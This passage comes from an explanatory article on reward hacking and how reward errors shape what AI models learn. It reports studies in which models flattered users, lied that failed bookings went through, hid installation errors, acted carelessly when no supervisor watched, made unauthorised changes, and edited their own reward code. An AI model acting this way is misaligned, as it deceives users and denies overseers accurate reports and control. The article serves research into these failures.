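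In Skalse and colleagues' account, the true reward is also a single number, and a proxy that ranks policies in the same order is perfectly safe, so using a single number isn't itself the problem. Compression into one number does harm only when it changes the order or hides a difference that matters, which is close to how the older definitions describe a bad proxy. Gao and colleagues had also explained the fall in true reward by responses unlike the proxy's training data, and they had a formula for the fall.

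The hypothesis makes some broader claims, including that hacking gets worse as models become more capable. Gao and colleagues found no such effect, but they compared only two sizes of policy, neither of which was capable by current standards. The hypothesis also holds that models progress from exploiting superficial features, such as length, to exploiting the grader and eventually the software around it. The claim about shared blind spots may be the most distinctive, because it implies that repeated retraining could leave some faults in place indefinitely. The diminishing gains from retraining are compatible with this but don't demonstrate it. Wang and colleagues give no way to measure how much a reward compresses, so the hypothesis can't yet predict which of two proxies will fail first and is more useful for sorting known failures than for forecasting new ones.

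### When imperfect proxies work

Imperfect but easily measured proxies often work well, as OpenAI acknowledged in its post on the racing boat. Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022, despite their theorem, that developers who took some care had usually been able to avoid reward hacking. For example, people strongly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, even though InstructGPT's reward model often mispredicted their choices.

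When a policy first moves away from its starting point, it mostly produces responses that the reward model can judge accurately, and many of the easiest ways to raise the score are real improvements. Even a crude proxy can be useful if training stops there. More comparisons and a larger reward model allow training to go further. It also helps if the starting policy is already good and if cheating is harder than doing the task. The boat had neither advantage, because its starting policy could not race and it could score more in the lagoon than on the course. OpenAI suggested starting from human demonstrations, since nearly everyone who plays the game tries to finish the race.

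Developers also need a way to notice when the true reward stops rising, because the proxy's score will keep going up. Gao and colleagues could see the peak because their gold model scored every response. With a real chatbot, the nearest equivalent is a fresh set of human judgements, which can show that the reward model has gone wrong. But these judgements won't show the problem if the policy has learned to write responses that only look better to people. Gao and colleagues note that their experiments couldn't capture this gap between people's judgements and their real intentions.

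## What happens when the grader is wrong or can be influenced?

A program that grades maths answers might occasionally give a wrong score for no particular reason, which is a random error. It might also reject every fraction written as a decimal, which is a systematic error. An AI grader might accept any answer that sounds confident, and a model in training can cause that error by learning to sound confident. Random errors mostly slow training down. Errors that the model can cause may leave it worse than before training, even if they are rare at first.

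### Random and systematic errors

Suppose a pass/fail grader gives the wrong score with probability e, whatever the response. If an action really succeeds with probability p, its average score is

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

If a grader mistakes success for failure, or failure for success, with probability e, an action with success rate p has an average score of e + (1 − 2e)p. The first term is the same for every action, so the gap between two actions with success rates p and q shrinks from p − q to (1 − 2e)(p − q). The better action still has the higher average score as long as e is below 0.5. For example, when e is 0.2, actions that succeed 80% and 50% of the time score 0.68 and 0.50 on average. When e is 0.5, every action averages 0.5, and when e is higher, the ranking reverses.

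A smaller gap takes more attempts to detect. For actions that succeed about half the time, the number of attempts grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2e)², which is 2.8 when e is 0.2 and 25 when e is 0.4.

Now suppose the grader makes no mistakes on short answers but passes 80% of the wrong answers that are long. A policy that writes short answers and gets 80% of them right scores 0.8. A policy that writes long answers and gets 50% right scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, so training favours the worse policy, and more attempts make this more certain. If 5% of the starting model's answers are long and half of those are wrong, the grader misjudges only 2% of that model's answers, a tenth of the error rate in the random example, where the better policy still scored higher.

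Gupta and Joshi surveyed 58 studies of faulty graders in *Checking the Checkers* (2026) and also concluded that the type of error matters more than how often it occurs. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of maths questions, and a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a standard test, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. The formula doesn't explain every result, since a Llama model of similar size collapsed when only 30% of rewards were reversed. Random errors can also lower the final result when training is short or has a KL penalty.

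The survey also describes an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, whose grader wrongly passed any answer that contained the trigger word "python". The model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct grader. When the trigger was instead an answer that began with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The damage depended on how often the model already produced the trigger and how much extra reward the trigger earned. A trigger that worked only half the time didn't cause this damage, because the extra reward was too small for the model to learn to use the trigger.

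### When no learner can do well

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) asked in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* whether a clever enough learner could overcome false rewards. They measured the learner's regret, which is how much less true reward it earns than a policy chosen with knowledge of the true rewards.

One of their examples is a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum. Suppose the sensor shows a reward of 1 for each hour in the shower and 0 for each hour of baking, and the robot can't tell whether these readings are correct or swapped. If it spends a fraction f of its time in the shower and the rest baking, it misses an average reward of 1 − f per hour if the readings are correct and f if they are swapped. At least one of these is always a half or more, and the worst possible policy misses 1 per hour.

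Everitt and colleagues proved that if any true reward and any corruption are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. For each possible world with rewards between 0 and 1, there is another in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r but an agent observes the same scores. The agent behaves the same way in both worlds, so it loses in one whatever it gains in the other.

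This isn't surprising if scores can be wrong in any way. But the researchers also considered much easier problems, where good situations were common, the learner could move about freely, and at most two situations actually had false scores. They constructed cases in which the learner still missed a fraction 1 − 1/n of the maximum reward in the long run, where n is the number of situations that might have false scores. With 100 such situations, the learner missed 99% of the maximum reward. A learner that used the scores only as evidence about the true reward generally did no better than one that maximised the scores.

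The difficulty is that the robot learns the shower's score only while standing in the shower, so nothing ever contradicts it. Everitt and colleagues showed that the problem goes away if the robot can also learn about the shower from elsewhere, for example from a person's careful evaluation. One source known to be reliable is enough. Otherwise, if at most q situations give false readings, the robot needs readings from more than 2q of them, and the majority will be right. With at most one false reading, three readings are enough. The learner can then work out all the true rewards, and its average regret falls towards zero. (A later section covers feedback designs based on this idea.)

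A majority vote works when a few sensors are broken because most of the others still give correct readings. It is less useful when judges share a bias. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that found nine leading AI judges were together worth only about two independent votes. Asking more people doesn't help either if most of them like flattery.

### Flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic found that training on human preferences made models more likely to repeat a user's own opinion. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues examined the preference data and found that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written flattering response to a truthful one. It is still unclear how much flattery comes from preference training and how much a model has already picked up from ordinary text.

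The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which added a reward for users' thumbs-up clicks, showed how serious this problem can become in a real product. OpenAI writes that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

The update had done well on OpenAI's usual tests, and the small group of users who tried it beforehand seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and trusted the users' reactions. The trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it measured user approval, much as the new reward did. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It later promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour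 block a release even when the numbers look good.

Flattery appears to have fallen since then, though it is hard to say by how much. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored 70 to 85% lower than its predecessor on flattery and on encouraging delusions. Google also reported a reduction for Gemini 3. On BrokenMath, a test of whether models go along with plausible but false mathematical claims, the best model tested still did so 29% of the time. These figures are hard to compare because researchers disagree about what to count. In a 2026 study by Ye and colleagues, the 106 experts surveyed broadly agreed that flattery is a serious problem, but not on which behaviours qualify. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2026 that adapting an assistant to a user over repeated sessions can make it more flattering.

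### Training on users' ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when user ratings are the main reward. Language models played the users, and the model being trained was a small Llama model that already had safety training. In one task, a booking assistant's tool failed, and users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted this. The assistant learned to tell them that their bookings had gone through.

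In another task, users wanted a therapy chatbot to approve of things like drug use or theft. When only 2% of users rewarded such approval, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged only them. This strategy maximises average ratings, because it pleases the 2% without lowering ratings from the other 98%. The chatbot scored no differently from the original model on tests for flattery and toxic language. Paid raters are harder to target, since a model usually has no information about who will judge it.

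The researchers then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some tasks, but the booking assistant switched from lying to talking users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Adding ordinary safety training didn't reduce the harmful behaviour much but improved scores on standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was. Real people might not rate these replies as the simulated users did, but the therapy result suggests that a model could learn the harmful behaviour even if only a few did.

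### Judges who can't check the answer

A model can also win approval by making wrong answers more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024; a different Wen) trained a model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers. People then had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. Training with a reward model based on general human preferences raised the share of answers people approved by 9.4 percentage points but barely changed the share that were correct. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 46.7% of its answers before training and 70.2% after.

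A second experiment rewarded a model for writing programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. Students had ten minutes to judge each program. They were wrong 31.3% of the time about programs the model wrote before this training, and 45.7% of the time about programs it wrote afterwards. Some of the trained model's faulty programs passed every test the students wrote.

However, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the story experiment's code. The code cut the stories so short that, for about 87% of questions, the model didn't have enough information to find the answer. The reward model never saw the story, so it could only favour arguments that sounded good, and the model being trained couldn't learn to be right.

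When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story and switched to a newer Llama model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. With the newer model and the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall, so the original result may also depend on the choice of model. They tested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. They agree that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The original study still shows that a model can become more persuasive without becoming more accurate, but it is weak evidence that this happens when the model and its grader have the information they need.

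### Judges who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses cases where the judge has no way to get some of the information. In its main example, an assistant installs software, and a person judges its work from a log. The assistant can add a command that keeps error messages out of the log.

Suppose a successful installation is worth 6 to the user, a failure with a visible error is worth −5, and a hidden failure is worth −6 because it is harder to fix. If half of all installations fail, reporting errors is worth 0.5 on average and hiding them is worth 0. But a user who sees an empty log may think the assistant never tried to install the program, an outcome worth 0. If she thinks there is only a 10% chance of a hidden failure, she values the empty log at −0.6, and hiding errors appears to be worth 2.7 on average. Hiding errors looks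 better to her than reporting them unless she puts the chance of a hidden failure above 83%.

Lang and colleagues proved that when partial information makes the wrong policy look best, the judge must overestimate that policy more than the truly best one, underestimate it less, or both. This is because a policy's apparent value equals its true value, plus the amount by which the judge overestimates it, minus the amount by which she underestimates it. The researchers call raising the overestimate "deceptive inflation" and lowering the underestimate "overjustification". Their example of overjustification is a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how much work he has done, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

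The proof assumes an unlimited number of comparisons, so collecting more of them doesn't help. Modeling what the judge believes when she sees an empty log can help. In four small simulations, training with such a model found the best policy three times, while standard training never found it. But nobody knows a real person's beliefs that precisely, and in some cases even perfect knowledge of them leaves the true reward uncertain.

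### Faulty judges and faulty rubrics

Programs that check answers are usually too strict. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected maths answers, which found that 38.5% were correct. Most of these used an unexpected format, notation or language. One model learned to answer in Chinese because its checker rejected correct answers in English.

AI judges accept wrong answers more often than they reject correct ones, and accepting wrong answers is the more dangerous error if the policy can learn how to trigger it. In one training run, 94% of the model's responses ended up as just the words "Thought Process:", which its judge tended to accept. In another experiment, half of the runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. A judge that is accurate before training may become less accurate during it, because the answers change. The share of wrong answers that one judge caught fell from 68%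 to 17% as the model writing them became stronger.

When a judge scores responses against a rubric, errors can come from the rubric as well as the judge. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the two problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and scientific questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three more capable models then checked the judges' decisions. The researchers counted a point as wrongly awarded only if all three rejected it.

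With the weak judge, the share of newly earned points that were wrongly awarded rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as giving credit for a two-part criterion when the response covered only one part.

Using a stronger judge during training didn't fix the problems with the rubric. The three more capable models compared medical answers from before and after this training. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they didn't. Training had made the answers more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and much longer. In the rubrics the researchers analysed, about 90% of the weight rewarded what a response should contain, because it is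 easier to list useful facts than every way an answer could mislead. The researchers didn't test whether changing this balance would solve the problem, and the final verdicts also came from AI models, which may be biased.

Some grader biases do more harm than others. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a method of building known biases into a judge and checking whether training exploits them. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment of this type in which policies began exploiting six of eight biases after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two.

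### Why random rewards sometimes help

Training on random rewards can raise a model's test accuracy, even though good and bad actions score the same on average and the model should therefore learn nothing. When Shao and colleagues (2025) gave random rewards to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in maths, its accuracy on the MATH-500 test rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on a newer competition, AIME 2025.

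Shao and colleagues thought the explanation was clipping, the limit that PPO and GRPO place on each update. It usually stops a token's probability from changing by more than about 20% of its current value. A token with probability 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but one with probability 0.01 can only rise to 0.012. For a token at 0.9, the upper limit is 1.08, which a probability can't reach. Random updates could then strengthen whatever the model already tends to write. Qwen often worked through problems by writing code, which happened to make it more accurate.

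*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen could reproduce the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On newly generated ten-step calculations, random rewards did not meaningfully improve performance. In the paper's account, clipping still plays a role by helping the model retrieve memorised answers.

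Neither explanation has settled the question. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites other experiments in which random rewards didn't reliably improve reasoning and sometimes harmed it. Gupta and Joshi describe another view, that clipping is too weak to explain the gains and that stronger models benefit more, including some outside the Qwen family. The memorisation account fits the difference between old and new tests well, but it doesn't easily explain gains in models that hadn't seen the test. A higher score on an old test is therefore poor evidence that a grader is accurate. Researchers can check whether the gain depends on the grader's accuracy by training a second copy of the model on random rewards.

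### Changing the grader itself

Reward tampering means changing the process that produces the reward, for example by editing the scoring program or the records that program reads. A model that flatters a judge is not tampering with the reward, because it leaves the scoring system unchanged.

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes an experiment on whether milder forms of cheating can lead a model to tamper with its own reward. The researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious misconduct, from agreeing with a user's politics to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then gave it access to a copy of the code that calculated its reward. The model had never been trained to tamper, but it changed the code in 45 of 32,768 trials and tried to hide the change in seven of those. A model trained only to be helpful never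 changed the code in 100,000 trials.

The tampering rate was low, about 1 in 700, even though Anthropic had designed the tasks to reward dishonesty, told the model it was in training and given it a private place to plan. Training the model not to flatter made tampering much rarer but didn't eliminate it.

Tampering can become far more common when a model earns reward for it during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a small model, Phi-4-mini, could overwrite the program that tested its code. By the end of training it cheated in 99.9% of attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems. In another study where models could overwrite the test code, only two of eight learned to cheat. Models learned to cheat most easily when they had little chance of earning the reward honestly.

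## What happens to consequences that nobody scores?

A score can be right about everything it covers and still leave something out. In the refund example, all twenty tests were correct, but none checked the log file where the program wrote customers' card numbers, and better tests of the refunds wouldn't check it either.

When the reward leaves something out, the effect of training depends on whether doing that thing lowers the score. Keeping card numbers out of the log has almost no effect on the score, so training may strengthen the model's existing tendency to log them or leave them out. But checking the finished program for leaks of private data takes turns. If each attempt has a limited number of them, a model that skips the check has more left for passing the tests, and training will reinforce skipping it.

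### Trading away what the reward omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens when scored and unscored things compete. In one example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but reward only the first two, which are easier to measure. The true value is the sum of all four. The example represents users' limited attention by capping the sum of the squares of the four quantities at 100.

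Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 each, and diversity and well-being at 6 each. The true value is 16, and the squares add up to 80. The system can raise revenue and engagement to about 3.7 each without changing the other two, which brings the true value to 19.5. The best possible value is 20, with all four at 5. But the reward keeps rising until revenue and engagement reach 7.1 each and the other two are at zero. The true value is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

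This happens because, as long as some diversity is left, the system can exchange it for more revenue. A system that settles at the highest reward has therefore pushed every omitted quantity to its minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that the true value can fall without limit. For example, suppose x is scored and y is not, x + y can be at most 0, and the true value is −e^(−x) − e^(−y). The true value is −7.5 at x = −2 and y = 2. It improves to −2 when both are 0, but drops to −148 at x = 5 and y = −5. It keeps falling as x rises and y drops further, because each gain in x adds almost nothing while each loss in y subtracts more than the last.

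The proof needs some strong assumptions. Everything people value must draw on the same limited resources, and at least one omitted quantity must be able to get very bad. States of the world that are extreme in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, and the system must keep optimising the same reward. Real training usually stops much sooner, and many omitted quantities can fall only so far, like diversity in the first example. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect losses from long optimisation, but not a way to predict their size.

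### Side effects in language-model agents

In 2017, DeepMind researchers published AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small puzzles that each have two scores. The player sees one score, while a hidden one measures what the designers really want. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the puzzles into text and gave them to four language models, including GPT-5-mini and two Qwen models with 235 billion parameters. The prompts contained the grid and the possible moves but did not describe the goal or what counted as safe.

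In the side-effects puzzle, a box blocks the way to the goal, and taking the shortest route means pushing it into a corner where nobody can get it out. The models' visible scores averaged 32 to 42 out of about 45, and their hidden scores were 6 to 10 points lower. The gap is better evidence of how cautious the models are by default than of whether they disobey, since nobody had told them that the box mattered.

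Another puzzle has a shortcut across a forbidden square. The visible score includes the penalty for crossing it only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden score always includes it. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the visible score and 13.4 on the hidden one. Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller Qwen models on the visible score. Before training, these models played so badly that the two scores showed no such gap. Training improved both scores for the largest model, which has 14 billion parameters, but opened a gap between them, with the visible score reaching about 40 and the hidden score about 25.

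Çağatan and Zhao blame the gap on poor exploration, because the models found the shortcut early and never tried the safe route. The researchers tested prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer memory of past moves and finer credit assignment, but none of these closed the gap. Better exploration seems unlikely to close it. When the supervisor is away, the safe route is longer and earns a lower visible score, so a model that tried it would learn to avoid it.

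A good hidden score can also be an accident. One puzzle tests whether a player avoids a square that may switch the player off. A Qwen model scored very well because it mistook the square for an object to collect, walked into it and concluded that it had picked the object up. Çağatan and Zhao found this only by reading the model's reasoning. They did not train any model on the box puzzle or test a penalty for side effects.

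*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured side effects in more ordinary work. Its 201 tasks involve email, calendars and support tickets, and each comes with a list of the changes the user has authorised. For example, an agent answering a customer's email about an outage might also comment on an internal ticket without being asked to. Across 11 models, 15.2% of runs included an unauthorised change, and about half of those included one that people outside the organisation could see.

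Checking only whether the task was finished would miss much of this, since 12.8% of successful runs also included an unauthorised change. However, that figure includes deliberately ambiguous requests, where the agent should ask a question first and any change counts as a violation. Those tasks have no goal to check, so every run counts as successful. Without them, the figure was 4.1%. Not every unauthorised change is harmful. Still, success rates were a poor guide to how careful a model was. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both completed about 88% of tasks, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%.

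The benchmark doesn't show whether training caused this behaviour, and companies have since released stronger models. But a developer who rewarded a model only for passing the benchmark's checks of the finished task would reinforce careless successes as well as careful ones.

### Penalising change in general

One remedy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model is to hold everything that the reward omits at its starting level. The recommendation system would then stop at a true value of 19.5, and every gain in its reward would be a real gain. But developers can't hold a quantity steady if they haven't thought of it, so researchers have tried penalising change in general. The usual form is

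reward − β d(s, s′)

Here s is the current situation, s′ is a situation to compare it with, d measures the difference between them, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) showed in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that poor choices of s′ and d can themselves cause bad behaviour.

If the baseline s′ is the starting situation, the agent may prevent changes that other people want. In a simulated restaurant, agents learned to take sushi off a conveyor belt before a hungry customer could eat it. If s′ is instead what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own good work. In another test, agents earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell from the end and broke, then put it back so that it would break as it would have without them.

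Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action, and by including that action's later effects. But this comparison can still miss side effects. If an agent driving on a winding road did nothing for a moment, the car would crash and spill any coffee inside, so the agent would receive no penalty for spilling the coffee itself.

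The choice of the measure d also matters. If it depends only on whether the agent can get back to s′, it penalizes breaking one vase as much as breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues instead averaged the loss of access across all possible situations. With this measure, agents took the longer route in the box puzzle and left the box where they could still move it. But the calculation covers every pair of situations, which is feasible only in tiny worlds. Some versions of the penalty also led agents to disable their off switch when the comparison was with never acting.

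Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, found a cheaper measure. They gave the agent a second, arbitrary reward and penalised changes in how much of it the agent could still earn:

penalty = λ |Q(s, a) − Q(s, nothing)|

Q(s, a) is the best return on the second reward that the agent could get after taking action a in situation s. If breaking a machine lowers that return from 10 to 4, and λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 6 = 0.6. The second reward has nothing to do with the machine's purpose, but Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying things makes most goals harder to reach, so one arbitrary goal can reveal a lot of damage.

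They tested this in SafeLife, a game in which patterns of living cells grow and die, and the player can easily wreck patterns that have nothing to do with the task. The table compares agents trained with the penalty to agents trained without it:

| Task | Reward | Damage to other patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns | higher | 28% as much |
| Building patterns in a more crowded world | lower | 63% as much |
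| Building patterns while new cells appear at random | 11% higher | 39% as much |
| Removing patterns | about the same | about 75% as much |

The penalty didn't always reduce the agent's reward, but its benefit varied a lot between tasks. When the researchers made the penalty much stronger, the agent stopped moving altogether. They tested agents on the same levels used for training. The method also does nothing about damage during training.

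For a language-model agent, a simple substitute is to ask before acting. *Task Success Is Not Enough* reports that telling agents to confirm changes first cut unauthorised changes by 52 to 71% in three models, while success rates fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. The drop in success might be smaller in practice, where a user can say yes and let the agent continue.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also propose that people keep revising the reward, so that it always includes whatever currently gives the most value for the resources it uses. This guarantees an improvement as long as the system changes the world slowly compared with the revisions, and gives up unscored things only to gain more of the scored ones. If the system might destroy things for almost no gain, the only plan that guarantees no loss is to switch it off at once. Cursor revised its reward in this way, but only after it had noticed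 the problems.

### Results that arrive after the score

Some consequences go unscored only because the episode has already ended. The shopping-assistant experiment described earlier dealt with this by simulating the outcome of a purchase before asking for a judgement. Liang and colleagues also calculated the actual value of each purchase to the buyer. Buying nothing scored 0, a product that failed the buyer's requirement scored −1, and the cheapest suitable product scored 1, with lower scores for more expensive suitable products. Among the 200 people, those who used the assistant trained on immediate judgements averaged −0.16, which is worse than buying nothing, while those who used the one trained on simulated outcomes averaged 0.43.

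The method works because the assistant can't improve the simulated outcome by raising hopes. A judge who has seen only the conversation has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the assistant can influence that guess by making the purchase sound more promising. The simulated outcome comes from a model that isn't given the conversation. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation therefore gives the assistant no incentive to mislead.

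That removes one incentive, but others remain. If the simulator wrongly predicts that expensive televisions never break, training will favour recommending them. If it predicts only whether a product meets the stated requirement, a television that doesn't fit in the buyer's living room still counts as a success. The researchers recognise that a simple simulation may not be enough for decisions with many stages.

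Training on simulated outcomes had some benefit outside the shop. On a set of tests for made-up information, the small Llama model's average score rose from 0.44 to 0.50, compared with 0.43 after training on immediate judgements.

The same group looked more closely at the effect of immediate judgements on honesty. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, took 1,200 shopping scenarios and made three versions of each. The information given to the assistant showed that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, showed that it didn't, or left the matter open. Another language model then classified what the assistant told the customer. The table shows how often the assistant claimed that the product had the feature:

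| What the assistant knew | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The product lacked it | 11.8% | 67.9% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |

When the answer was unknown, the share of replies that admitted it fell from 62.3% to 9.7%.

The researchers also tested whether the assistant still had the correct information. They asked it multiple-choice questions about the feature and treated the probabilities of its answers as its beliefs. From these they calculated an index of indifference to truth, 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between those beliefs and what the assistant told customers. An index of 0 means claims follow beliefs perfectly, or reverse them perfectly, and 1 means the two are unrelated. The index rose by about 0.29 with training. Liang and colleagues conclude that the assistant mostly still had the information but had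 become less committed to reporting it. Multiple-choice probabilities are a rough measure of belief, and these were small models trained only to satisfy a simulated customer. A commercial assistant's reward would normally include other things, such as accuracy.

### Why guessing pays

A reward for accuracy can also discourage a model from admitting ignorance. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so any guess that could be right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Many verifiable rewards use the same scoring, and Wang and colleagues also warn that checking only final answers encourages guessing.

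Suppose a model attempts a hard question eight times and produces one lucky guess, four wrong guesses and three answers of "I don't know". GRPO assigns the lucky guess an advantage of +2.65 and each of the other seven attempts −0.38, so the update discourages the honest answers exactly as much as the wrong guesses.

Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers and telling the model the size of the penalty. With a penalty of k, a guess that has probability p of being right earns p − k(1 − p) points on average, which is above 0 only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). If k is 3, answering is worthwhile only above 75% confidence. At 80% confidence, an answer earns 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average, and at 60% it loses 0.6. In the group of eight, the lucky guess would now get +1.44, the wrong guesses −0.98 each and the admissions of ignorance +0.83 each.

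The penalty has to suit how the model is used. A doctor looking up a dose may want 99% confidence, which requires a penalty of 99, while someone looking for ideas may prefer a guess. A penalty can also stop a model from learning. If a model is right 10% of the time on one kind of question, it loses 2.6 points on average by answering when the penalty k is 3, so training will teach it to decline. Training then has few right answers to reinforce, much as with the model that learned to call every puzzle infeasible.

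Researchers can also measure how often a finished model guesses. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model failed to answer correctly and calculates how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. A model that never declines therefore gets 100%, even if it makes few mistakes.

The scoring of wrong answers is only one possible cause of a high guessing rate, because companies use different training data, instructions and rewards. The rate also covers only the questions a model doesn't get right, and these differ between models. A model that gets 80 questions out of 100 right and guesses on 10 of the other 20 has a guessing rate of 50%. One that gets 40 right and guesses on 15 of the other 60 has a rate of 25%, yet it gives more wrong answers. A better test would train two copies of one model with different penalties for errors. The shopping experiment compared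 one model before and after training, so it is stronger evidence that a reward can make a model say "I don't know" less often, although that reward was for customer satisfaction.

### Learning when the score is missing

Recording a missing score as 0 can teach an AI system the wrong behavior, though it is a tempting choice because training programs usually need a number for every attempt. Suppose a household robot carries dishes carelessly, which saves time worth 0.2 but breaks a dish each time, a loss of 1. The owner deducts the 1 only when she is at home. If the robot counts a missing deduction as 0, carelessness scores −0.8 when she is in and +0.2 when she is out, so the robot learns to be careless whenever she is out. The models in the supervisor puzzle behaved in much the same way.

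Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024) describe tasks like this in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*. (A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement-learning task.) Every action has a true reward, but the learner doesn't always observe it. Missing rewards are marked as missing, and the learner has to maximise the true total, including the rewards it doesn't observe. The robot would learn the penalty of 1 for a broken dish while its owner is at home, and apply it when she is out. This works only if breakages matter equally whether or not she sees them, and if she is at home often enough for the robot to learn the penalty.

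The learner needs an estimate of the missing score, which has to come from similar cases where the score was visible. Leaving out the unscored attempts is not enough. Cursor did that with invalid tool calls, and its model kept making them.

A learner may also be able to give up some reward in exchange for feedback, for example by asking a person to check its work. Suppose it has ten tasks and two methods. Method A is worth 0.5 points per task. Method B is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0 per task, and the learner can find out which only by trying it once and having the result checked. Without a check, the learner expects 5 points. With one, it expects 0.5 from the trial and 0.75 from each of the other nine tasks, because it can then choose the better method. The total is 7.25, so the check is worth up to 2.25 points. With only two tasks, it would be worth up to 0.25. Krueger, Leike and colleagues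 (2020) point out in *Active Reinforcement Learning* that calculating the exact value of such feedback is intractable even for simple choices between a few options, so learners have to rely on rules of thumb.

Both approaches assume that the reward exists and that somebody could reveal it. If nobody checks a consequence, the learner can only assume a value for it. A learner that assumes the worst will be cautious, but it may refuse useful work. In the refund example, the training program wouldn't even record that a score for the card numbers was missing, because nobody had thought of scoring them.

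## How often do current models exploit flaws in their tasks?

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models, ranging from under 1% to well over 50%. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* tests each model as an agent in 25 scenarios and averages the share of runs in which the model cheated. The table combines figures from the tracker with others from Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026).

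| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan defines cheating broadly, to include tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one example, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. This deletion is closer to the unscored side effects in the previous section than to fooling a grader.

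The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences near the top may be chance. The average rate also doesn't show how cheating is spread across scenarios. A model that always cheats in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others scores 4%, the same as a model that cheats 4% of the time in every scenario. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

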